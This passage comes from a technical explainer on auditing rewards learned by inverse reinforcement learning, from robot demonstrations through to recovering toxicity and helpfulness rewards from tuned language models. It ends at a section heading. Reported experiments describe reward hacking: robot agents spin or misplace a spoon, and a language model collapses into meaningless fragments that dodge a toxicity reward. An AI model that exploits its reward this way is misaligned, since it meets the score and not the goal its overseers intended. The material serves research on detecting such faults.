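Skalse and Abate note that IRL is related to revealed preference, but deals with sequences of decisions instead of single ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each choice by an optimal expert gives a linear inequality in the weights, and a standard linear-programming solver can check whether all the inequalities can hold at once. Let $c$ now be the penalty for each step. The operator's detour of 2 extra steps in the first building requires $w \ge 2c$. Suppose that in another building the operator goes through the water even though a dry route would take only 1 extra step. This requires $w \le c$. If neither steps nor water can be rewarded, both inequalities hold only when $w = c = 0$, which is the useless all-zero reward. The auditor has to exclude it, just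 as Afriat's conditions exclude a shopper who is indifferent to everything.

The solver can also find the smallest gap that a single reward can achieve in both buildings. With $c = 1$, this gap is 0.5, at $w = 1.5$. If the threshold is 0.1, no wet-tile penalty will pass, so the auditor should stop adjusting the penalty. Either the reward lacks a feature, such as a power socket next to the wet tile in the first building, or an assumption about the operator is wrong.

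*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a noisy expert's estimated reliability as a warning sign. The method infers the feature weights together with the Boltzmann parameter $\beta$, which represents that reliability. If no weights explain the behaviour well, the best estimate of $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector to make values of $\beta$ comparable.

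One example is a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. Its reward has three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop.

| Demonstration | Inferred weights | Estimated $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, keeps the cup close to the table perfectly | Correct | Highest available |
| Real person, keeps the cup close to the table | Correct, but less certain | Moderately high |
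| Simulated, keeps the cup away from the person's body perfectly | Almost any weights equally likely | Lowest available |

The third demonstration is flawless, but it gets the lowest $\beta$ because distance from the person isn't one of the features.

A clumsy expert would get a low $\beta$ too, so the auditor should check whether the behaviour is as random as the estimate implies. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has only a step cost, and the operator takes the long route in 20 runs out of 20. The best estimate of $\beta$ is 0, which would mean the operator chooses at random. But random choices would produce this record about once in a million attempts, so noise is a poor explanation. A missing feature, a false belief or a closed route would explain it better.

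A missing feature can also look like slight noise. Bobu and colleagues point out that a reward with many features may explain a demonstration fairly well even when the person cares about something the reward leaves out. They expect the omission to show up only after many varied demonstrations, when some reward can explain each one but no single reward can explain them all.

### Finding the cause of a failure

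The steps below start with facts that the auditor can check directly and leave changes to the reward until last.

1. Measure the gap again on new recordings, and check that the threshold makes sense for the reward's scale. If the best return came from a trained agent, the agent must reliably outscore the expert.
2. Find the behaviour that scores higher than the expert's, and try it in the real environment under the conditions the expert faced. For the robot's $w = 0$ reward, this means sending the robot down the short route, or checking the maintenance log for the days of the recordings. If the behaviour wasn't possible, correct the model of the environment and recompute the gap.
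3. Show the expert the better-scoring behaviour and ask why they didn't choose it. They may mention a hazard that the recordings leave out, or say that they didn't know the route existed. Check the explanation where possible, because people can be wrong about their own reasons.
4. Find the states where the expert loses reward, and see whether the losses are scattered or repeated. If they are scattered, use a noisy behavioural model or a range for the expert's known losses, with the noise level or range set from other evidence. If they are repeated, look for a false belief, a missing option or a fault in the reward.
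5. Recompute the gap with other plausible discount rates and transition probabilities. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, the result is undecided until the auditor can measure those quantities better.
6. Test whether any reward of the same form fits. If one does, the weights are the likely problem. If none does, look for a missing feature, starting with whatever distinguishes the situations where the expert's choices seem to conflict.
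7. Change the reward, then test it on recordings that played no part in steps 1 to 6, including some from another environment and some of bad behaviour that ought to fail.

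## Can the test detect a reward that relies on spurious features?

A spurious feature appears alongside good behaviour in the data but isn't what makes the behaviour good. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever a human driver brakes. A reward learned from recordings of the driver could give points for braking while the light is on, although the driver never brakes because of the light.

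The optimality test detects a reward that relies on a spurious feature only if, in the test environment, pursuing that feature would score higher under the reward than the expert's behaviour does. If the feature and the expert's real aims favour the same behaviour there, the reward passes.

### A reward for blue tiles

Suppose the three tiles on the delivery robot's long, dry route are blue. A candidate reward gives 1 point for each blue tile and has no penalty for water. It still gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point per step. The long route then returns 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 and the short one 10 − 2 = 8. The operator always takes the long route, so the gap is 0.

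Now the robot moves to a new building with the same layout, where the wet tile is blue and the long route is plain. The operator's real wet-tile penalty is 3.

| Building | Reward | Long dry route | Short wet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Candidate | 9 | 8 |
| First | Operator's real reward | 6 | 5 |
| New | Candidate | 6 | 9 |
| New | Operator's real reward | 6 | 5 |

A robot trained on the candidate takes the wet route in the new building, which costs the operator 1 point on every run.

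More recordings from the first building would not reveal the problem. Both rewards put the long route 1 point ahead there, so they predict the same choices even from a noisy operator. Ranking the two routes and standing still wouldn't help either, because both rewards give the same order.

The test would have detected the candidate if the bonus had been bigger. At 1 point per tile, the bonus only cancels the cost of the step, so the robot gains nothing by pacing back and forth on the blue tiles. At 2 points per tile, the robot gains 1 point for every extra step, and the best policy is to pace until time runs out, so the operator's gap would be large.

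### Demonstrations in changed environments

If the auditor records the operator in the new building, the candidate fails. The operator takes the dry route, which is worth 6 points under the candidate reward, while the best route is worth 9, a gap of 3.

A different building exposes the candidate only if the change separates colour from water. In the earlier building with the 8-step dry route, the operator goes through the water. If all the tiles there are plain, the candidate also scores the wet route higher, by 8 to 2, so it passes again. An auditor who already suspects colour could repaint the first building's floor so that every tile is plain. The candidate would then score the short route at 8 and the operator's route at 6, and only colour could explain the new gap.

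An auditor with no particular suspicion needs another way to choose environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environment for each demonstration that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisy, with a known temperature.

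In the blue-tile example, the operator's choices in the two buildings are enough to determine both the bonus and the penalty. Let $b$ be the bonus for a blue tile and $w$ the penalty for a wet tile, and suppose the operator chooses only between the two routes. The choice frequencies in the first building show that the long route scores 1 point more than the short one, so $-2 + 3b + w = 1$. The new building gives $-2 - b + w = 1$. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $4b = 0$, so the bonus is 0 and the penalty is 3.

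Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment is at most the sum of two terms. One term shrinks as the expert gives more demonstrations, but the other stays the same because it comes from differences between rewards that none of the training environments can reveal.

They tested this with sets of 10 small simulated environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 environments that the algorithm had never seen:

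| Source of demonstrations | Loss, evenly varied training set | Loss, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| All ten in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments were evenly varied, most of the gain came from using more than one. Choosing them carefully mattered more when some were nearly redundant. In a separate experiment with 100 mazes, the algorithm reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where every goal was out of reach. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same. An auditor could do something similar by giving the robot's operator a room with blue and plain tiles and no delivery to make.

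The experiments used small environments and known features, and few robots have either. *ConTraIRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to four simulated walking and swimming bodies. It learns a reward from several combinations of physics and goals, then tests it on combinations left out of training. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for considering the new environment while inferring the reward, for instance when drivers are recorded on a test track but the car will drive on city streets.

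### Edited inputs

It is often cheaper to edit the reward's input than to collect new demonstrations. The auditor changes one feature, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the score changes. For a single tile, leaving out the cost of the step, the results would be:

| Tile | Candidate | Operator's real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, dry | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, dry | 1 | 0 |
| Plain, wet | 0 | −3 |
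| Blue, wet | 1 | −3 |

Painting a tile changes the candidate's score by 1, while wetting it makes no difference. The auditor still needs a reason to think that colour shouldn't matter, because the recordings from the first building fit either view.

If the reward is a neural network that takes images as input, the auditor may not know which features to edit. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to get ideas. A gradient saliency map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For video games, they instead blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded the change in score. They then edited inputs by hand to test these ideas.

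One of their networks scored steps in an 11 by 11 grid, where an agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The network took pictures from before and after each step as input, and learned from the true rewards on an expert's runs. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later picture. This was surprising because an agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the later picture doesn't show where the goal was.

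Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 1 point whenever no goal was visible, and their edits supported this. When they deleted the goal, the score was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the agent scored about 0 for reaching one of them, and with many goals the score was negative.

Yet this reward still worked in a new environment with two goals. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for every other step, so agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that it would fail badly if the environment contained an object that made all the goals disappear.

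The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The most salient part of the screen for the reward network was the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied mainly on the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Seaquest reward became very noisy while the Breakout reward hardly changed. But agents trained on the learned rewards without the display earned 58% as much as agents trained on the true reward in Seaquest and only 35% as much in Breakout, so the loss was smaller in the game where the learned reward had an obvious spurious feature. Saliency maps and edits to the input show what a learned reward depends on, but not how much an agent would lose by maximising it.

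In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made a controlled version of the blue-tile problem. A simulated robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training images for any one task, the larger cube always has the same colour. The researchers trained reward networks on comparisons between runs, then swapped the colours and measured how often the networks gave the better run the higher score.

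| Task | Original colours, one task | Swapped, one task | Swapped, four tasks | Swapped, four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

In the pulling task, a network that scored perfectly on the original colours chose the wrong cube in 95% of pairs after the colour swap. Training on all four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two.

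The method in the last column adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the network's internal representation. Training then pushes the network to predict each preference using only the part of the representation along that direction. A program supplied all the reasons and they were always correct, so real people's explanations might help less.

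*Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes the same weakness in reward models trained on large collections of robot recordings, which can misjudge scenes that differ only in appearance. Another remedy, used in *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), is to have a language model guess what the demonstrator meant. In one example, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The system infers this broader aim and uses it to match new objects to familiar ones. This adds knowledge that the demonstrations lack, but the result depends on the guess being right.

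### Training a new agent

Edits test only the features that the auditor thinks of. Training an agent on the reward can expose faults that nobody suspected, because training favours any behaviour that raises the score.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* for three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. "Causal confusion" is their term for learning to rely on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

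| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and the agent moved its joints far faster than anything in that data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. The network gave more reward the further back the spoon went, so the agent moved it towards the back of the patient's head.

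The optimality test would have detected all three rewards, if we treat the agent trained on the true reward as the expert. In the reaching task, this expert scored 3.4 under the learned reward and the spinning arm scored 45.0, so the gap was at least 41.6. The gaps in the other two tasks were at least 153 and 6.3. Unlike with the 1-point bonus for blue tiles, an agent could outscore the expert by pursuing these features in the environment where the reward was learned.

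Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds made the reaching agent much better. It didn't help with feeding, where the main fault was how the network used a relevant input, the position of the spoon. Removing relevant inputs hurt performance. Taking information about the food out of the reward network's inputs cut the feeding agent's success rate from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

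### Why a small error can cause a large loss

High accuracy on new comparisons did not protect any of these rewards. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fluri and colleagues (2025), who showed that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, the return an agent loses by maximising the learned reward instead of the true one.

A short calculation shows where the loss comes from. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, and let $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ be their optimal policies. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ under $\hat R$,

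$$J^{\pi^*}(R) - J^{\hat\pi}(R) \le \big|J^{\pi^*}(R) - J^{\pi^*}(\hat R)\big| + \big|J^{\hat\pi}(\hat R) - J^{\hat\pi}(R)\big|$$

The left side is the regret. The right side adds the learned reward's error on the best policy's runs to its error on the trained agent's own runs. Prediction error on the training data may not reflect either error, because the training runs came from other policies.

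Suppose the delivery robot's training data contain 999 runs of the long route and 1 of the short route, which goes through water. Water ruins the motor, so the true penalty for entering it is 300, but the learned reward ignores water. Its average error on these data is only 0.3 points per run. An agent trained on the learned reward takes the short route every time, where the error is 300, and gets a true return of −292 instead of the long route's 6.

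Tien and colleagues saw this pattern when they added noise to the preference labels. On the training data, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward, by EPIC distance, than those learned from clean labels, but they were further from it on the states that the trained agents visited.

### Making the agent test harder to pass

The test needs a new agent, because one trained alongside the reward can do well even if the reward is bad, as in the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and trained new agents on it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training the original agent for 8 million steps instead of 1 million improved that agent but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled agent supplies mostly good runs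 for comparison, so the reward network learns too little about the clumsy behaviour of new agents.

The auditor can also change the task. In *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a simulated arm has to reach a point in space, and the demonstrations cover targets inside a 20 cm cube. New agents trained on a reward from AIRL, an established IRL method, succeeded 96% of the time with targets in that cube. With targets spread over a 55 cm cube, they succeeded 34% of the time, no better than a policy that copied the expert. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until an agent trained on it acts like the expert. Agents trained on its reward succeeded 100% of the time in the smaller cube and 76% in the larger one.

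In a simpler navigation task, the AIRL reward was high only near the paths the expert had taken, as if being on those paths were the goal. But with three times as much training, an agent got close to the real goal. So an agent's failure in a new setting may mean that the reward is hard to learn from, even if the policy that maximizes it is correct.

An agent can also learn to rely on a spurious feature when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Before attributing bad behaviour to the reward, the auditor should check that the reward scores that behaviour at least as high as the expert's.

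A tie can be enough to cause problems, as Luo and colleagues found with Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. They used it to fine-tune a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's record of success as the reward instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

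Before the fine-tuning, Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so in only 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. An expert who always opened the middle drawer could have almost no gap under such a reward, because opening the wrong drawer would score about the same.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Most of the arm's early failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The rule can be applied using only runs from before training. In a second task, stacking cubes, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% of runs in the predicted arrangement and did not rise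 in the other two.

To repair the reward, they edit the video it scores. For each run, they render the video again with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, and score the new version. Opening the wrong drawer then gets no reward, because that drawer doesn't move in the new video. They tested the trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 8% of trials before training on either reward, 24% after training on the original Robometer reward, and 11% after training on the edited one.

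## What has been found when the method is applied to language models?

Some researchers use a language model as the expert, treating its responses as demonstrations and inferring a reward that would explain them. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so each episode has a single step. The auditor therefore doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities or guess a discount rate. But there are so many possible responses that any sample contains only a tiny fraction of them.

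The expert is usually a model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the auditor compares it with the same model before that tuning. The inferred reward therefore describes what the tuning encouraged. It is evidence about what people want only if the reward used in the tuning reflected their preferences well.

### Why the reward is a ratio of two models

Tuning normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases reward without one can drift into nonsense. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the model being tuned. For one prompt, the tuning tries to maximise

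$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the original. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and plays the same role as the temperature in earlier sections.

To find the best policy, multiply each original probability by $e^{R/\alpha}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

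$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

If we put this expression into $J(\pi)$, the original probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

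The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and one can recover a fully tuned model's reward as a scaled log-ratio of probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a model answers a complaint politely 60% of the time and rudely 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weights are 0.6 × $e^2$ = 4.43 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the tuned model is polite 91.7% of the time. The scaled log-ratio is then 0.21 for the polite answer and −0.79 for the rude one. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the rewards. Adding the prompt term, 0.5 × ln 4.83 = 0.79, to each log-ratio recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

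An auditor usually can't compute the prompt term, because it is a sum over every possible response. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that two rewards explain the same pair of models exactly when the difference between them depends only on the prompt. The auditor can therefore learn how much better one answer to a complaint is than another, but not whether a polite answer to a complaint has a higher reward than a correct answer to an arithmetic problem. The scale of the reward is also unknown unless the auditor knows $\alpha$.

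The last formula for $J(\pi)$ also gives the optimality gap. For any candidate reward, the gap is $\alpha$ times the divergence of the expert from the policy that would be optimal under that reward, much like the gap for a Boltzmann expert making a single choice. An all-zero reward no longer passes the test, because under it tuning would change nothing, and its gap in the example is 0.13. But the log-ratio has a gap of zero for any tuned model, so using the test to support it would be circular.

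The derivation assumes that the tuning reached the optimum. If an engineer had stopped tuning once the model was polite 80% of the time, the inferred difference in reward between the two answers would be 0.49 instead of 1. A response that never came up during training may keep roughly its old probability, which makes it look as if it were neither rewarded nor penalised.

### Learning the ratio from samples

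An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could calculate the log-ratio directly, which gives a number for each response but no explanation of it. For some models, only the text is available, and an auditor can fit a separate scoring function to it instead.

Suppose the auditor draws one response from each model and shuffles the two. Given responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that the tuned model wrote $y_1$ is

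$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2) + \pi^*(y_2)\,\pi_0(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where every term is for the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The original probabilities and the unknown $Z(x)$ cancel. If one answer to the complaint is polite and the other rude, the tuned model wrote the polite one with probability 88%.

This is the formula used to train reward models on human preferences, so the auditor can label the tuned model's response as "preferred" and train an ordinary reward model. But the label now records which model wrote the text. If tuning accidentally made the answers shorter, the fitted reward will favour short answers even though the original reward did not depend on length.

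### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the training reward. To try to recover this reward, they froze the original model and trained a single linear layer on its internal representation of each text. The layer learned to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a double penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

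The first test was a toy version in which the model completes sentences of the form "The [person] is [adjective]". Before tuning, 151 of 500 completions were toxic, and afterwards none were. Even in this simple setting, the inferred reward had a precision of 0.75, meaning that a quarter of its positive classifications were wrong. Adding toxic examples improved the inferred reward, while adding non-toxic ones made it worse.

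Joselowitz and colleagues' main experiment used 500 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They report accuracies of 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, although their abstract gives "up to 85%". A breakdown in an appendix implies lower accuracies. The smaller model's reward recognised 99.2% of non-toxic comments but only 50% of toxic ones, while the larger model's recognised 74.0% of non-toxic comments and 95.2% of toxic ones. Because half of the comments were toxic, the overall accuracies come to 74.6% and 84.6%.

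For an audit, agreement with the training reward matters more than agreement with human labels. The larger model's inferred reward matched the training reward on only 72% of the test comments. The inferred reward alone was right on 14.6% and the training reward alone on 13.4%, so the two were about equally accurate. Some of the inferred reward's accuracy may also have come from the human labels, because the training pool was 1,500 comments from the same labelled collection, which the researchers treated as perfect demonstrations.

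Joselowitz and colleagues also edited comments to see how the scores changed. In one comment, the writer told a Wikipedia editor to stop changing a page and ended with an insult. Removing the insult raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but the smaller model's inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's inferred reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27.

Fitting the smaller model's reward took 60 passes through the data, and the researchers kept a copy of the reward after each. Eight of the copies classified comments about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since each reward might reflect a different human preference, but that seems too generous because the copies come from one run on the same data and nothing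 ties them to different people. Part of the variety is also harmless, because adding a constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for non-toxic text.

The method failed when the tuning had failed. In one set of runs, tuning barely changed how toxic the models were, and the reward inferred from the smaller model classified every comment as non-toxic. An auditor who gets a result like this learns that the two models behave alike on the chosen prompts, but cannot tell from it what the training reward was.

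As a final check, the researchers tuned the original models again, this time on the inferred rewards. The table shows how often these retuned models produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing toxicity.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on training reward | Tuned on inferred reward | Tuned on reward inferred from a badly tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
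| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward did about as well as the original. It also matched the original for the larger model, but this is weak evidence because tuning on the original reward lowered that model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

### A better classifier can be a worse reconstruction

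In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues from the same group at Imperial College London later tried to reduce the number of rewards that fit. They gave extra weight to "failures", pairs of responses that the inferred reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They used 20,000 pairs for each of four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters.

A simple form of STARC measures the distance from the training reward. It subtracts the average from each set of scores, divides each set by its total size, and adds up the differences between the two sets, so 0 is perfect agreement and 2 is exact opposition. The table shows results for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The F1 score measures how well the reward classifies text, and the best possible score is 1.

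| Method | F1 score | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Same, with failures found from the inferred scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Same, with failures found from true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the version without true labels was the best classifier, but it was further from the training reward than plain maximum entropy IRL. This contradicts their statement that it came closest. An auditor who chose between these two by F1 score would have picked the less faithful reconstruction. The version closest to the training reward needed true labels, which an auditor of an unknown reward would not have.

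The method had more success in retraining. Tuning a 360-million-parameter model on a failure-aware reward lowered toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the original training reward. A learned reward can help lower toxicity even if its individual scores don't match those of the original.

### The Alignment Auditor

A single inferred reward doesn't reveal how many others would have fitted. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore used Bayesian IRL, which produces a probability distribution over rewards. Their reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation of a response. Let $\theta$ be the list of weights and $\Delta\phi_n$ the difference in these numbers between the tuned and original models' responses in pair $n$. After seeing the data $D$, the distribution over weights is

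$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_n \sigma\big(\theta^\top \Delta\phi_n\big)$$

Up to a fixed scale factor, the posterior distribution over the weights is the prior $p(\theta)$ multiplied by the probability of the observed labels under the logistic formula. The prior centres every weight on zero. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

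Bou and colleagues tested the method on seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Most experiments concerned toxicity and used responses of about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. They also tried a helpfulness task, in which an existing reward model served as the true reward.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy on pairs | F1 score on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 billion | 0.752 | 0.751 |
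| Toxicity | 8 billion | 0.773 | 0.847 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 0.725 | 0.630 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 0.729 | 0.645 |

On helpfulness, a model eight times as large improved accuracy on pairs by less than half a percentage point. An accuracy of 0.729 is hard to judge because it measures how often the inferred reward gives the tuned model's response the higher score, and even the true reward would often fail to do that. In the complaint example, both models give the same kind of answer 58% of the time. The true reward is no better than chance on those pairs, so its overall accuracy is 66%.

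The published calibration figures also have a problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. When a reward scores the wrong response in a pair higher, it gives the right one a probability below 0.5, so the squared difference for that pair is more than 0.25. With 27.5% of pairs wrong, the Brier score must be above 0.068, but Bou and colleagues report 0.051 for the smaller model on helpfulness. The two figures must be based on different pairs or different definitions, so the claim that the probabilities are well calibrated needs checking.

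The most important result came from training a model on the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues split the toxicity data into five rounds, each starting from the previous round's posterior. They then tuned the original model on the average reward from each round. The model tuned on the first-round reward learned to hack it, and its answers shrank to fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Training was unstable, and final toxicity was higher than with the later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the answers stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as far as it did with the true reward.

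Accuracy on pairs did not reveal this fault. In a separate comparison, inference in a single round scored 0.760, slightly above the 0.752 for all five rounds. Accuracy probably missed the fault because both models in the data wrote mostly fluent text, so the pairs contained little evidence about fragments. An auditor who measured only accuracy would have approved a reward that was unsafe to optimise. Checking whether the retrained model outscored the expert might have exposed the fault.

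### Does a narrower posterior mean a more accurate reward?

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower posterior. They measure its width by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, and they present this drop as evidence that the inference had become less ambiguous.

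The drop looks enormous partly because it is a total over many weights. The model in this comparison, Llama-3.2-1B, represents text with 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight. A drop of 701 across those weights means that the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by about 16%. Totals for different models aren't comparable. The 8-billion-parameter model had a lower log-determinant, −1,285, but it has twice as many weights, and the uncertainty about a typical weight was greater than in the smaller model.

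A narrowing posterior is also guaranteed by the mathematics. Take one weight with variance $v$, and let $\Delta\phi_n$ now be the difference in its feature for pair $n$. When the approximation has been fitted as well as possible, with the logistic formula's scale set to 1, the variance before and after a round satisfies

$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{after}}} = \frac{1}{v_{\text{before}}} + \sum_n (\Delta\phi_n)^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big]$$

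where $p_n$ is the predicted probability that the tuned model wrote the response labelled as its own. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so the variance can't grow, whatever the labels are. Bou and colleagues propose treating a wider posterior as a warning that the data conflict or the reward has the wrong form. With this model, widening can only mean that the fitting hasn't finished.

Meaningless labels can produce a narrower posterior than informative ones. Suppose there are 100 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response apologises and the other doesn't. The reward has a single weight, for apologising, with a prior variance of 1. If a coin toss decides which response is labelled as the tuned model's, the predictions stay near 0.5, and each pair adds about 0.25 to the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance). The standard deviation falls to about 0.20. If the labels are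 correct and the tuned model wrote the apology in 90 of the pairs, the predictions are near 0.88, each pair adds about 0.11, and the standard deviation is about 0.29.

The width of the posterior shows how precisely the data determine the weights if the reward has the right form and the labels follow the logistic formula, but it doesn't test whether either condition holds. For example, if the tuned model's responses are always both shorter and less toxic, but length is the reward's only feature, the posterior will narrow around a preference for short answers.

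The comparison between one round and five is also hard to interpret. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches, because the probabilities of the labels multiply. If the single round used all the data, the difference in width must come from the approximation or from unfinished fitting, since each round had its own 3,000 optimisation steps. If the single round used a fifth of the data, the posterior after five rounds is narrower mainly because it uses five times as much data.

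Other measurements are needed to show that the later rewards were better. On single texts, the probability that the reward scored a non-toxic text above a toxic one was 0.795 after one round and 0.832 after five. The retrained models also stopped producing fragments. However, to measure toxicity, the researchers needed a classifier for the property that the tuning had targeted.

The posterior helps detect unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether they could detect the affected responses. The variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected response above a normal one 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–71% for the average reward and 55–58% for a toxicity classifier. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a response's distance from the training data. The formula would produce a correlation close to this anyway,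 because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the square of each feature. The features are centred on the training average, so unusual text gets a high variance. The variance can therefore help an auditor find where the reward is extrapolating, but it would not flag a wrong reward for ordinary text.

### IR³ and the search for hacked features

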